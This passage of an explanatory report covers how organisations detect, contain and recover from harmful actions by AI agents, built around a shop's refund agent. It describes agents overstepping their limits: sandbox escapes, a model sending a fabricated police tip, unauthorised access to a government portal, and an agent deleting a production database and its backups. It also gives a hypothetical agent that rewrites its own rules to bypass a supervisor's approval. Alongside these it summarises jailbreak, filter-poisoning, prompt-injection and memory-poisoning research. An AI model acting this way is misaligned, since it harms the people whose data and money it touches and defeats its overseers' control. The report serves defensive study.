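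Before restarting the agent, developers need to rebuild it from verified copies of the model's weights, the surrounding software and the tool settings, and patch or report any vulnerability it used. They then need to confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. They can test the controls by replaying the incident. The most reliable replay feeds the agent's recorded actions to the new controls without running the model, which might act differently the second time. The shop's staff would run Sunday's requests for about 2,000 customer records through the new rules and see how many get through. Passing this test shows that the controls catch Sunday's attack, but not how they would handle a different one.

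The agencies recommend that work resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and that the organisation document its decision and the remaining risk. The leaders' approval means little unless they have the full record. During OpenAI's outage in early July, the leaders who handled the response did not know about the agents' message board.

An incident during training needs extra care, because the model may learn from how its developers respond. If they reward it whenever the monitor flags nothing, it may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later.

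### Slow detection and slow notification

The supervisor had two minutes between the decoy alert and the stop, but some developers took months to discover or disclose what their agents had done. Mitiga's co-founder counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions by agents in training or tests, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

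On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that the tip went undetected for 72 days, which puts the discovery at about 28 September. Anthropic could not tell the police that the tip was false during this delay, known as the time to detect. Security tools look for activity such as scanning and password theft, and a single message to a police force resembles neither. This is a good reason to also compare an agent's actions with its allowed scope.

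On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that administers public health insurance. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. That delay combines the time OpenAI took to detect the access and the time it then took to notify the victim. OpenAI's monitoring would be mainly to blame if it discovered the access on day 80, but a discovery on day 10 would point to its lawyers and managers. Either way, until someone tells the victim, it can act only on what its own monitoring finds.

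Google took about four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model committed in May. This delay measures something different from the other two, because a company may suspect a breach long before confirming it. The figures for all three cases come from a commentary by the co-founder of a company that sells security services, so they are better evidence that delays last weeks or months than of precise differences between developers. They also exclude undiscovered incidents. Johnson reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer. If so, the typical delay could be much longer than the published ones.

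The Vanguard USA reports that a bill in the United States Senate would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Such deadlines usually start when the company learns of the incident, so they can shorten the second part of the Australian delay but would not have shortened the 72 days in which Anthropic was unaware of the tip. Contracts can help a deployer in a similar way. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop's participants saw a need for stronger terms on when a vendor must tell its customers about an incident. The shop would want such a term from its model supplier, which may learn of a fault before the shop does.

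### What the practices leave out

Under the October practices, the agencies do not count actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as control incidents, because they class those actions as instructed. In the sharpest criticism of the practices, Mitiga's co-founder calls this a blind spot, since injection is among the most likely ways for a deployed agent to go wrong.

The Sunday incident shows how hard it is in practice to tell whether an agent was instructed or acted by itself. The fraudster told the agent to email the addresses but said nothing about an administrator's key. The agent looked for one by itself after the program held its replies, which could make that part a control incident. At 02:15 the supervisor knows only that somebody or something has tried the decoy. She may not find the text in the delivery field until Monday, and if the agent was following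 an instruction from a source that has since vanished, she may never learn that the instruction existed.

The agencies present the practices as an addition to existing cybersecurity guidance, written to help the frontier industry "prevent, prepare for, and respond rapidly to" incidents in which AI systems do not act as intended or authorised. They would presumably reply that an injection is an attack by an outsider, which SP 800-61 already covers. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) likewise separates attacks on AI from misuse and malfunction. This division is reasonable for deciding which experts should study a case, but it hardly matters for containment, because the supervisor revokes the same keys and preserves the same evidence whoever is to blame, and can classify the incident later. It matters more for reporting, because a developer embarrassed by its agent's conduct has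 some incentive to blame an injected text, which would take the case out of the voluntary reports on control incidents.

Another complaint is that the agencies list four layers to monitor (the model, the surrounding software, the machine and the network) but omit identity, meaning the accounts, keys and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. The table of services above shows why identity matters. The omission is only partial, because the practices include limiting access and revoking credentials, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the agencies also refer readers to federal guidance on protecting identity tokens. Mitiga detects and investigates intrusions in cloud services, where identity records are a main source of evidence, so its co-founder has a commercial reason to stress them. The advice to give every agent its own short-lived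 key is still sound.

The objection on behalf of victims is harder to answer. None of the outside organisations that the agents reached was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The agencies ask developers to accept reports from outsiders, to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and to share transcripts with their responders. But a hospital or small software company that finds an unknown agent in its systems gets little help from the agencies on whom to call or what to ask for. It can use SP 800-61 to handle the intrusion, as it would for any other, but it has no way to reach the one organisation that can switch the agent off. Hugging Face had the same problem during its weekend in July.

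### False alarms and essential services

Stopping an agent has a cost even when the alert is real. Suppose an hour without automatic refunds costs the shop £150 in staff time and lost goodwill, and an attack that continues for an hour costs £2,000, the limit on total refunds. Stopping the agent then makes financial sense if the chance of a real attack exceeds 150 ÷ 2,000, or 7.5%. The decoy alert, which is right a third of the time, justifies a full stop, but the weak warning sign, which is right about 1% of the time, doesn't. This calculation counts only money, and the supervisor should stop the agent on much weaker evidence if it might be leaking addresses, because a leak can't be undone.

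ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports that the security company Check Point argues a kill switch should be the last resort. Check Point wants immediate, automatic shutdown when an outsider has hijacked an agent, but thinks agents more often cause problems by pursuing their own task too stubbornly. For those cases it recommends steering, in which software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous ones and offers a safe alternative. In Check Point's own experiments, steering stopped attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did with no protection. However, Check Point sells security products and ran the tests in a research setting. Its scheme also requires the defender to know whether an outsider is in control, which the supervisor at 02:15 does not. Its warning about sensitive controls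 is more persuasive, because people who lose half-finished work to false alarms start looking for ways around the system.

The shop has several options between steering the agent and stopping it completely. It can hold one refund, let the agent draft replies without sending them, or take away the payment key while leaving the rest of its access. Choosing a narrow step requires knowing what the agent has touched. Japan AISI warns that organisations without this knowledge may have to suspend whole systems, so it proposes judging AI systems by how well people can observe them as well as how well people can contain them. The first alert came from the shop's database log. The supervisor can also see from this log that the agent never touched the stock system, so that system can keep running.

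For an essential service, even a justified stop can do serious harm. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book urgent scans, and a decoy alert shows that something is wrong with it. Leaving the agent on may expose patients' records, but turning it off without a backup may delay a diagnosis. The hospital needs a way to book scans without the agent, even if it is slower. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* describes a similar approach, in which CISA asks operators of critical infrastructure to identify the minimum operations they must keep running and to practise running them with their systems isolated, including without internet, phone or cloud services. Matthew Rogers of CISA warns that short, isolated tests can mislead, because only a test of the whole system shows whether the plan works. He also suggests starting small. If the shop's staff spend one quiet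 morning paying refunds by hand, they may discover that only the agent has a working login for the payment service.

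## How can defences change after an attack is seen?

On Monday morning, the supervisor finds the instruction that the fraudster typed into the delivery field. If she restarts the agent as it was, he can place another order and try different wording, so the shop has to change something first.

Her options differ mainly in how long they take. Within minutes, she can change permissions or routing, for example by sending every order with a delivery instruction to a member of staff. This is crude, because it also delays honest customers who only want a parcel left with a neighbour, but it limits the damage while someone works on a better fix. Over the following days, the supplier of the shop's filter can retrain it to recognise the new attack. The slowest option is to retrain the model or redesign the agent, perhaps along the lines of CaMeL, so that the planning model never reads customers' text.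 This could take months, but it would deal with a whole class of attacks.

Software can make some immediate changes by itself. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes defensive agents that read security data and request an action. A program outside the model carries out the action only if it is on a list written in advance. In 13 of 18 trials of a simulated attack on a small company network, the request passed the checks and the action contained the attack. In four trials the program rejected the model's output because it had the wrong format, and in one the model requested no action. The list limits the harm a model's errors can cause, but a rejected request leaves the attack uncontained, so a person still needs to be alerted.

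### Learning from a few attacks

Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, and Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that its safety training often lags months behind the latest attacks. Developers can update a separate filter much more often, but a new attack provides few examples to train it on.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way around this for jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. The developer spots a successful jailbreak after the model has answered it. A language model then writes many variants that imitate the attack's style but ask for different harmful things. The developer trains a filter on these variants and on harmless queries, then tests it on fresh attacks.

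Peng and colleagues tried this with six known jailbreak strategies, three target models and five kinds of defence, generating 1,000 variants per strategy. The best defence was a retrained filter. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on altered versions, such as a coded request that used a different code. It refused only slightly more harmless queries. Much of the improvement came from the generated variants, as the average success rate was 12% without them and about 1.3% with them.

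An attacker who notices the fix will alter the attack, so the 15-fold figure is the more useful of the two. Even that figure may be optimistic, because Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance and did not design them to beat the retrained filter. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the technique might find ways to exploit it.

Piet and colleagues tested ways of updating a jailbreak filter, using about 3,900 jailbreaks that people had shared online and 19,650 harmless queries, all dated between February and December 2023. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained it every week on its own past judgements, without new labels from people. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed attacks from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining with correct labels.

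This worked because the attacks changed gradually. When a completely new kind of attack arrives, the filter labels it harmless and is then retrained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the filter or adapt to it, so their result applies to people who copy jailbreaks from websites, not to the persistent attackers in Nasr and colleagues' experiments. To catch new techniques, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets the model to answer other forbidden requests. It caught some attacks that the first had missed, but its higher error rate makes it better suited to alerting analysts than to retraining a filter automatically.

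Agents need a more elaborate version of this process, because their failures involve actions as well as text. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) proposes HARD, a system that examines the record of a failed run to identify which of the agent's safeguards should have prevented the failure. It then updates that safeguard while trying to preserve the agent's usefulness. If the refund agent emailed an address it should not have, HARD might change the check on outgoing mail and leave the incoming filter alone.

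### Updates to Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's deployed products use filters that developers can update after an attack. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trained filters on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filters. In Anthropic's public bounty against the first version, contestants found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many forbidden requests.

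Some weaknesses require a redesign. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model answer in disguised language. The original system used separate filters for the user's request and the model's answer, so neither filter evaluated the two together. The redesigned filter evaluates the answer in the context of the request.

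Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. With counts this small, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new design about a quarter of the time even if the two were equally strong. A two-stage version of the new design that needs less computation had almost the same rate as the new design (five in 569,000). This makes the improvement more believable, although the bounty rules and questions had changed.

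The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A few months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported an automated attack that evaded the latest deployed filter in 92–100% of cases on three Anthropic models.

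Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an urgent update to a model's defences. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters against misuse for hacking. Amazon researchers found a way to bypass them, and on 12 June the United States government imposed export controls. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and requests that the filter blocks now go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

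The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, much longer than the hours or days a laboratory experiment might suggest, although that time included discussions with the government as well as retraining. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions, on which Peng and colleagues' filters did noticeably worse. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

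Anthropic argues that the original bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but severity is useful for deciding how fast to respond. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others could obtain them. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

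### How much is a faster fix worth?

Suppose one attack on the shop's agent succeeds 200 times a day, and a fix cuts that by 90%, to 20 times a day. Over 30 days, the attack succeeds 6,000 times without a fix, 2,400 times if the fix comes after 10 days (10 × 200 + 20 × 20), and 780 times if it comes after one day (200 + 29 × 20).

Now suppose the attacker switches at the start of each week to a new variant that earlier fixes don't stop. A fix that takes 10 days always arrives after the attacker has moved on, so all 6,000 attacks succeed. With a fix that takes one day, 320 attacks succeed in each of the four full weeks and 220 in the last two days, for a total of 1,500.

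The last column of the table assumes that a fix also partly works against later variants. Once the first fix is in place, later variants succeed only 100 times a day, and a fix designed for the current variant still reduces this to 20.

| Time from first attack to fix | Same attack all month | New variant each week | New variant each week, with partial carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
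| 10 days | 2,400 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 days | 1,140 | 3,120 | 2,020 |
| 1 day | 780 | 1,500 | 1,100 |

A slow fix is therefore much more useful if it also works against attacks nobody has seen yet, as the generated variants in Rapid Response are meant to ensure. The time to a fix also includes the days before anyone notices the attack. If staff take six days to notice it and one to retrain the filter, the fix arrives just as the attacker changes variant, and faster detection would help more than faster retraining.

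Counting successful attacks makes sense only when each one does limited harm. At £90 per false refund, 780 successes cost the shop £70,200, a large loss but less than the £216,000 lost with the 10-day fix. If the first success sends the whole customer database to a thief, the next 779 add little harm. Peng and colleagues likewise warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single harmful output could do substantial damage.

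### Varying what the attacker faces

A defender can also use moving-target defence, which means changing the system before the attacker has finished studying it. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) gives the example of software diversification, in which a developer produces many versions of a program with different internal layouts so that an attack designed for one fails on the others.

For language-model agents, the defender can vary how the software marks untrusted text. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) introduced Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which encloses a user's text in separators chosen at random for each request. It stopped over 98% of the injection attacks in the paper's tests. Attackers should not be able to predict the separators, but *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) points out that the original method chose them from a fixed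 pool of 84. An attacker who saw one separator could reuse it, and an attacker who knew the whole pool could guess. If the software chose a separator at random for each email, an attacker making one guess per email would have about a 91% chance of at least one match in 200 emails, although a match does not guarantee that the attack works. The later version therefore generates new separators dynamically.

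*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar defence against forged data. Suppose a customer fills in the delivery field with text that imitates the end of that field and the start of another, "refund approved: yes". The database stores the text as one delivery instruction, but a language model may read it as two facts. The defence adds a random suffix to every genuine field name, for example changing "name" to "name_f7x9k2", and tells the model to rely only on fields with the correct suffix.

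The suffix helps only while it stays secret, because an attacker who learns it can make a forged field look genuine. Any description of an adaptive attacker should therefore specify what the attacker knows. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes attackers who know how the defence works from those who refine their attacks through repeated tries. A long random suffix can withstand the first kind, because knowing that suffixes exist does not reveal the current one. To withstand the second kind, the software must also keep the suffix out of the agent's replies and change it before anyone can use a leaked value. A suffix does not stop a customer from putting a false claim about a broken kettle in the correct field.

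Moving-target defence remains rare. *Rising From the Ashes* lists several obstacles, including a shortage of expertise and the need to make changes faster than attackers adapt, often within seconds. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found moving-target defence in only 5.4% of the 92 defence papers it analysed, and warns that it can make agents less reliable. For example, if the format of the refund agent's input changes with every email, the agent may treat two identical complaints differently, and staff will find mistakes harder to reproduce.

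### Poisoned feedback and over-blocking

When a filter learns from the attacks it sees, attackers can influence what it learns. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in jailbreaks and fed them into a copy of the Rapid Response process. The instructions made the model that writes variants of the jailbreaks produce harmless text chosen by the attacker, and the filter then trained on that text as if it were an attack.

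Eighteen poisoned jailbreaks were enough to affect about 1% of the 6,000 training examples. In some tests, the filter then blocked every harmless query in a particular format. In others, it missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a phrase the attacker had chosen. Huang and colleagues report that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its deployed safeguards. Their experiments used filters from Meta and models from Google, however, so the results do not show how vulnerable Anthropic's process is.

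They tested two safeguards. In the first, a language model screened each jailbreak before the variant-writing stage. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The second used a variant-writing model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. In a test targeting legal questions, this cut the false-alarm rate on those questions from 98% to zero. But the hidden instructions were fixed templates, and the resistant model was a version of Meta SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had already broken with adaptive attacks.

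People could also read a random sample of the generated examples before training starts. At the poisoning rate above, roughly 2% of the examples labelled as attacks would be harmless text. A reviewer who read 100 examples labelled as attacks would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one mislabelled example, but would still have to recognise it as sabotage. Huang and colleagues did not test such a review.

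Attackers can also use poisoning to make a filter block honest users. A rival of the shop might try to make the filter reject every email that mentions the shop's best-selling kettle. If those emails make up 0.1% of the shop's mail, blocking them all raises the share of blocked mail by only 0.1 percentage points, which staff could easily overlook. To detect the change, staff would need to compare the filter's results before and after each update on separate sets of harmless emails about different products, in different languages and formats.

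An honest fix can cause over-blocking even without a saboteur. Anthropic says its June filter flags more harmless coding requests. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson warning that refining filters against new threats may produce more false alarms. Redirecting a blocked request to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, reduces the harm from each mistake. Similarly, the shop could send a suspicious complaint to a member of staff instead of discarding it.

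A staged release can reveal the problem before it affects customers. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% rate by first running their new filter on real traffic without letting it block anything. Such a trial measures false alarms well if staff check what the filter flags, but it provides little information about attacks the filter misses.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) shows that developers can also correct over-blocking after release. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Over several weeks, it rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. This is good evidence that the update restored useful answers, but Anthropic did not publish how many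 harmful requests the new filter misses.

### Forgotten attacks and agents that change themselves

Retraining can also make a filter worse at stopping attacks it used to catch. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which even harmless additional training weakened a model's safety behaviour. The usual safeguard is to hold back some examples of every known type of attack from training, then test each update on them. An overall score is not enough, because a large improvement against a new attack could hide a decline against an older one.

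In their experiments, Huang and colleagues required the filter to classify at least 90% of held-out examples correctly for each of three jailbreak types. The poisoned filters met this requirement and still missed attacks that contained the chosen phrase. Held-out tests can therefore show that old attacks remain blocked, but they can reveal a hidden weakness only if they include its trigger. The shop should keep the previous version of its filter so it can switch back within minutes if the new one fails.

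Adaptation may be riskiest when an agent changes its own instructions, memory or rules. Suppose the refund agent notices that refunds above £100 wait for the supervisor while smaller ones go through at once. To clear its queue faster, it writes itself a note to split large refunds into several small ones. The agent has now removed the supervisor's check without any attacker's involvement, and a fraudster who discovers this can claim much larger sums. The experts at the Valencia workshop worried about this kind of self-made weakness.

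*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) rates agents that plan, act and learn continuously as very high risk and hard to audit. The rating is a judgement, not a measured failure rate. The concern also applies to systems such as HARD, which learn from records of failed runs. Those records can contain an attacker's text, much like the jailbreaks that Huang and colleagues poisoned.

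One safeguard is to let the agent propose changes but not make them. The supervisor would see the note about splitting refunds and reject it, and the total refund limit would stay in the payment service, where the agent cannot alter it. The *PocketAgents* trials give some support for letting a program outside the model make the final decision, although they covered only one simulated attack and did not test agents that rewrite their own rules. Evidence for human approval is weaker still, since none of these studies measured how often a reviewer catches a dangerous change. A reviewer will probably do better with one proposed rule a week than with fifty a day, so the shop could let the agent tighten its own limits immediately and send only changes that loosen them to the supervisor.

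## What can be restored after an agent does harm?

Suppose one of the fraudster's emails gets past every defence. The shop has recently allowed the refund agent to update order records as well as read them. At 10:00 the agent marks an undamaged kettle as returned, pays the fraudster £90 and emails him another customer's home address. It also saves a note in its memory that management has approved paying refunds without checks. The supervisor stops the agent at 10:20 and has to work out what she can restore.

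### Data, credentials, memory and model

She has four things to restore, and for each she needs to decide which state she can trust.

| What to restore | State that staff can trust | How the attack can return if staff leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data and systems, such as the order database | The last copy from before the first harmful action, checked against records the agent cannot change | An employee or another agent acts on the false return |
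| Credentials | New keys, because a thief may hold the old ones | Someone uses a stolen key to make the same changes again |
| The agent's memory and the documents it retrieves | Entries with a known, reliable source, or a copy from before the false note | The agent reads the note and pays the next fraudster |
| The model | A version that passed its tests and that nobody trained on the attacker's text | The model repeats what it learned, even with clean data around it |

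To find the first harmful action, the supervisor needs logs that the agent could not edit. For example, she can compare the payment service's own list of refunds with the order database. Credentials are the exception in the table because she should not restore them to an earlier state. Restoring an old copy of a machine may even bring back accounts or permissions that staff have since removed. Hugging Face therefore replaced credentials as well as rebuilding machines.

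The supervisor should replace the keys before repairing the database, because a thief who still holds a working key can undo the repair. She should restart the agent only after checking its memory.

### An edit, a payment and an email

The database edit is the easiest of the agent's three actions to reverse. The supervisor could restore the whole database from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a system's state, but going back to a 09:55 checkpoint would also erase every legitimate order since then. If an action log records the old value, the new value and the email that prompted each change, she can instead change only this order back from "returned" to "delivered". She also needs to check whether anyone has relied on the false entry. If the stock agent has added a kettle to the inventory, she has to correct that too.

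A transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, would have made the repair even simpler. If the agent's edit had stayed in an open transaction until it was checked, the database could have discarded it before anyone else saw it. However, the shop's database transactions cannot cover changes at a bank or in a stranger's inbox.

The supervisor may be able to cancel the £90 refund if the payment service has not yet sent it. Once the money has gone, she needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one she cannot erase. She can ask the fraudster to return the money or pursue him through his bank, but he may refuse or have spent it. An honest customer who received two refunds by mistake is much more likely to cooperate. Even if the money is returned, the shop has lost staff time and the use of its money for some days.

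The fraudster now knows where the customer lives, and nothing can undo that. The supervisor can warn the customer and, where the law requires it, report the leak to the regulator. These steps may reduce the harm that follows.

The shop can make more of the agent's work recoverable by delaying some actions. The agent could edit records at once, while the software around it holds payments and emails for half an hour. When the supervisor stopped the agent at 10:20, this delay would have let the shop block both the refund and the address. Honest customers would get their replies half an hour later, which few would mind.

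### Systems that undo an agent's actions

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting an agent act first and having a person judge the result, since a result is often easier to judge than proposed code. Their software pairs actions with ways to undo them. For a web service, it looks up the reverse action in a table, and if the table has none, a language model writes one. For a database, it can hold a transaction open until the user accepts the result, although other users may have to wait. It keeps earlier versions of files.

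When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the damage by restricting the agent's access. It gives the agent credentials only for services it finds named in the user's request. This would not have protected the address, because the refund agent needs to send email to do its job.

The reverse actions that a model writes are not guaranteed to work. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of action, after which the table records whether the reversal worked. One mistake may be tolerable for a chat message but expensive for a payment. Patil and colleagues did not report how often reversals succeeded, and they did not test GoEX against an attacker.

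Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much an undo function helps in *STRATUS*, a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Only one agent may change the system at a time. Before a repair, the software records the starting state and calculates a severity score from active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score has risen, an undo agent reverses the changes one by one, starting with the latest; otherwise, the changes stay. In one example, a bad software update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. STRATUS also blocks commands that it cannot undo, or converts them into reversible ones. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

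The STRATUS agent, running on GPT-4o, repaired 9 of 13 simulated failures in one benchmark, while the best rival agent repaired 6. STRATUS repaired only 2 when it had one attempt per failure, and 3 when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts. Most of the benefit came from returning the system to its starting state before retrying, because a failed repair often left the system harder to fix.

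STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems on a second benchmark, but this result is weaker evidence about real repairs. In eight of the problems, it tended to restart failing components, and a restart cleared the benchmark's artificial faults but would not have fixed a wrong setting. Chen, Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfect undo is difficult when an action affects outside systems.

The STRATUS tests covered faults, not attacks, and the severity score would be a poor guide to an attack. A thief who copies the customer database may set off no health alert and leave every machine running, so STRATUS could accept his changes as harmless. The intruder may also already be present in the starting state that STRATUS restores. Several cloud operators now report using similar agents in production, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cautions that each operator evaluated an agent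 it had built and that nobody has independently repeated the results.

### When a rollback repeats the harm

Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier checkpoint, can itself cause harm if the checkpoint covers only part of what the agent relies on. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 agent systems that offer rollback. Some save the agent's conversation and progress, others save its working files, and a few save an entire virtual machine. None can restore a bank account or someone else's mail server.

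The team ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. They returned each run to a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for five kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong after the rollback | How it could look at the shop | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out part of the agent's own state | The agent's progress returns to 09:00, but its notes keep the 10:00 entry | 67% |
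| The checkpoint combines parts from different moments | A claim carries a "checked" mark from after the check, but its text dates from before | 28% |
| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | The agent relies on an approval that the supervisor has withdrawn | 11% |
| The agent takes a different path the second time | The agent refused a claim before the rollback and accepts it afterwards | 68% |
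| The agent loses its record of an action that did take place | The agent forgets that it paid a refund and pays again | 2% |

Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the mismatch could change the task's outcome, so many of these failures are ordinary errors with no attacker involved. To test whether someone could exploit them, they sampled 30 confirmed failures and built an attack on each, assuming that the agent used an add-on containing the attacker's instructions. All 30 attacks worked. The 2% figure probably understates the danger to a shop, because most of the tasks involved local files or simulated environments and few sent anything to an outside service.

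Saving the whole virtual machine prevented the first two failures in the table, but it used more storage and computing power. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a related approach that restores the agent's context and environment together, while keeping information from the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. After an attack, that information would need checking because it could include the malicious text that caused the failure.

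Double payments need a different remedy. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the agent's record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded the action afterwards, recovery failed in 90 of the 96, typically because the agent repeated what it had already done. When it made the record first, recovery failed in 93, because the agent skipped an action it had never taken. The rates are this high because the team interrupted every workflow at the worst possible moment, so they don't measure how often agents pay twice in normal use. They do show that changing the order of the two steps doesn't solve the problem.

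The payment service can solve the problem by refusing duplicates. The shop attaches a unique reference to each refund, and if the service sees the same reference again, it returns the earlier result without sending more money. Engineers call such a request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The software around the model should create the reference, perhaps from the order number and the claim. If the model wrote it, a restored agent might write a new one, and the service would pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that restored agents tend to produce slightly different requests, and that a restore can also bring back a permission the agent has already used. It found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

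*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews two systems that keep better records of outside actions. ACRFence logs irreversible effects and checks the log after a restore so that the agent does not repeat them. Its developers demonstrated attacks and a prototype, but the protection depends on someone identifying which effects are irreversible. Planarian saves the agent's local state and records a compensating action for each remote change, then carries out those actions during a rollback. The review lists experiments for Planarian but no attack demonstrations. Planarian's rollback also requires that a compensating action exists and succeeds, and the shop cannot count on that for a refund to a fraudster.

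### Backups within the agent's reach

A repair also needs a copy that the agent has not destroyed. In 2026, an AI agent at PocketOS, an American company that provides software to car rental businesses, reportedly deleted the company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds. According to ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning*, nobody believes that a malicious outsider was involved. The agent was trying to complete an assigned task, and it had enough access to delete both the live data and the backups.

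When the founder asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed instead of verifying, but investigators would need to check that explanation against the logs.

ITPro does not report what PocketOS recovered or how, so the case is evidence of how a recovery plan can fail but not of how to rebuild a company's data. An executive at Commvault, which sells backup and recovery products, wrote the account. His advice that companies should review their recovery arrangements suits his employer, but it is sound. If the same key opens both the live system and the backup, the backup still protects against a disk failure but offers little protection against an agent that holds the key.

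Nine seconds is also too short for a person to step in, so the shop needs backups in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for, with a rule that nobody can delete a copy for 30 days. Moving files instead of deleting them, as STRATUS does, would also help if the agent cannot empty the place they are moved to. If every copy is gone, staff may still be able to rebuild some orders from the payment service's records and old confirmation emails.

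### Removing a planted memory

The supervisor could clear the refund agent's entire memory, but she would also lose the accurate notes. Deleting only the false note may not be enough. If the agent used that note at 10:05 to write a summary of the refund rules, the false approval remains in the summary.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to trace what a false memory has affected. The agent's software logs which memories contributed to each claim, plan, action and new note. Once someone has identified a false memory, a program deletes it and follows the log forward to everything that depended on it. The program keeps items that also have a clean source and sets aside unsupported notes that repeat details from the false memory. The agent then redoes only the affected steps it needs for a correct answer.

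In 150 test cases, the tracing method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. The tracing method kept every honest memory and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. These rates appear to count only cases that had recovered at first. If so, the recovery lasted in about 63% of all cases with the tracing method and about 68% with the alternative. For an agent that handles complaints every day, the alternative's more lasting repair is probably worth the extra model calls.

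The method requires complete logs, and someone else must first find the false memory. The tests used a fixed set of poisoned, outdated and misattributed memories, so they did not include an attacker who adapted to the repair.

Agents do much worse when they have to find the false memory themselves. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted malicious content in 310 realistic cases across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The content entered memory and stayed there 84.2% of the time. The agents were then given the same general request to clean up in every case. In 56.1% of the poisoned cases, the agent removed or neutralised the malicious content and kept all the legitimate memories it needed. Changing the memory system alone could alter this rate by up to 41.3 percentage points, so buyers should compare how well different systems support repair. The attacks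 were again fixed in advance, and a persistent attacker might write content that is harder to remove.

Such a test has to penalise both leaving poison behind and deleting too much. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory operations, uses a score that does this:

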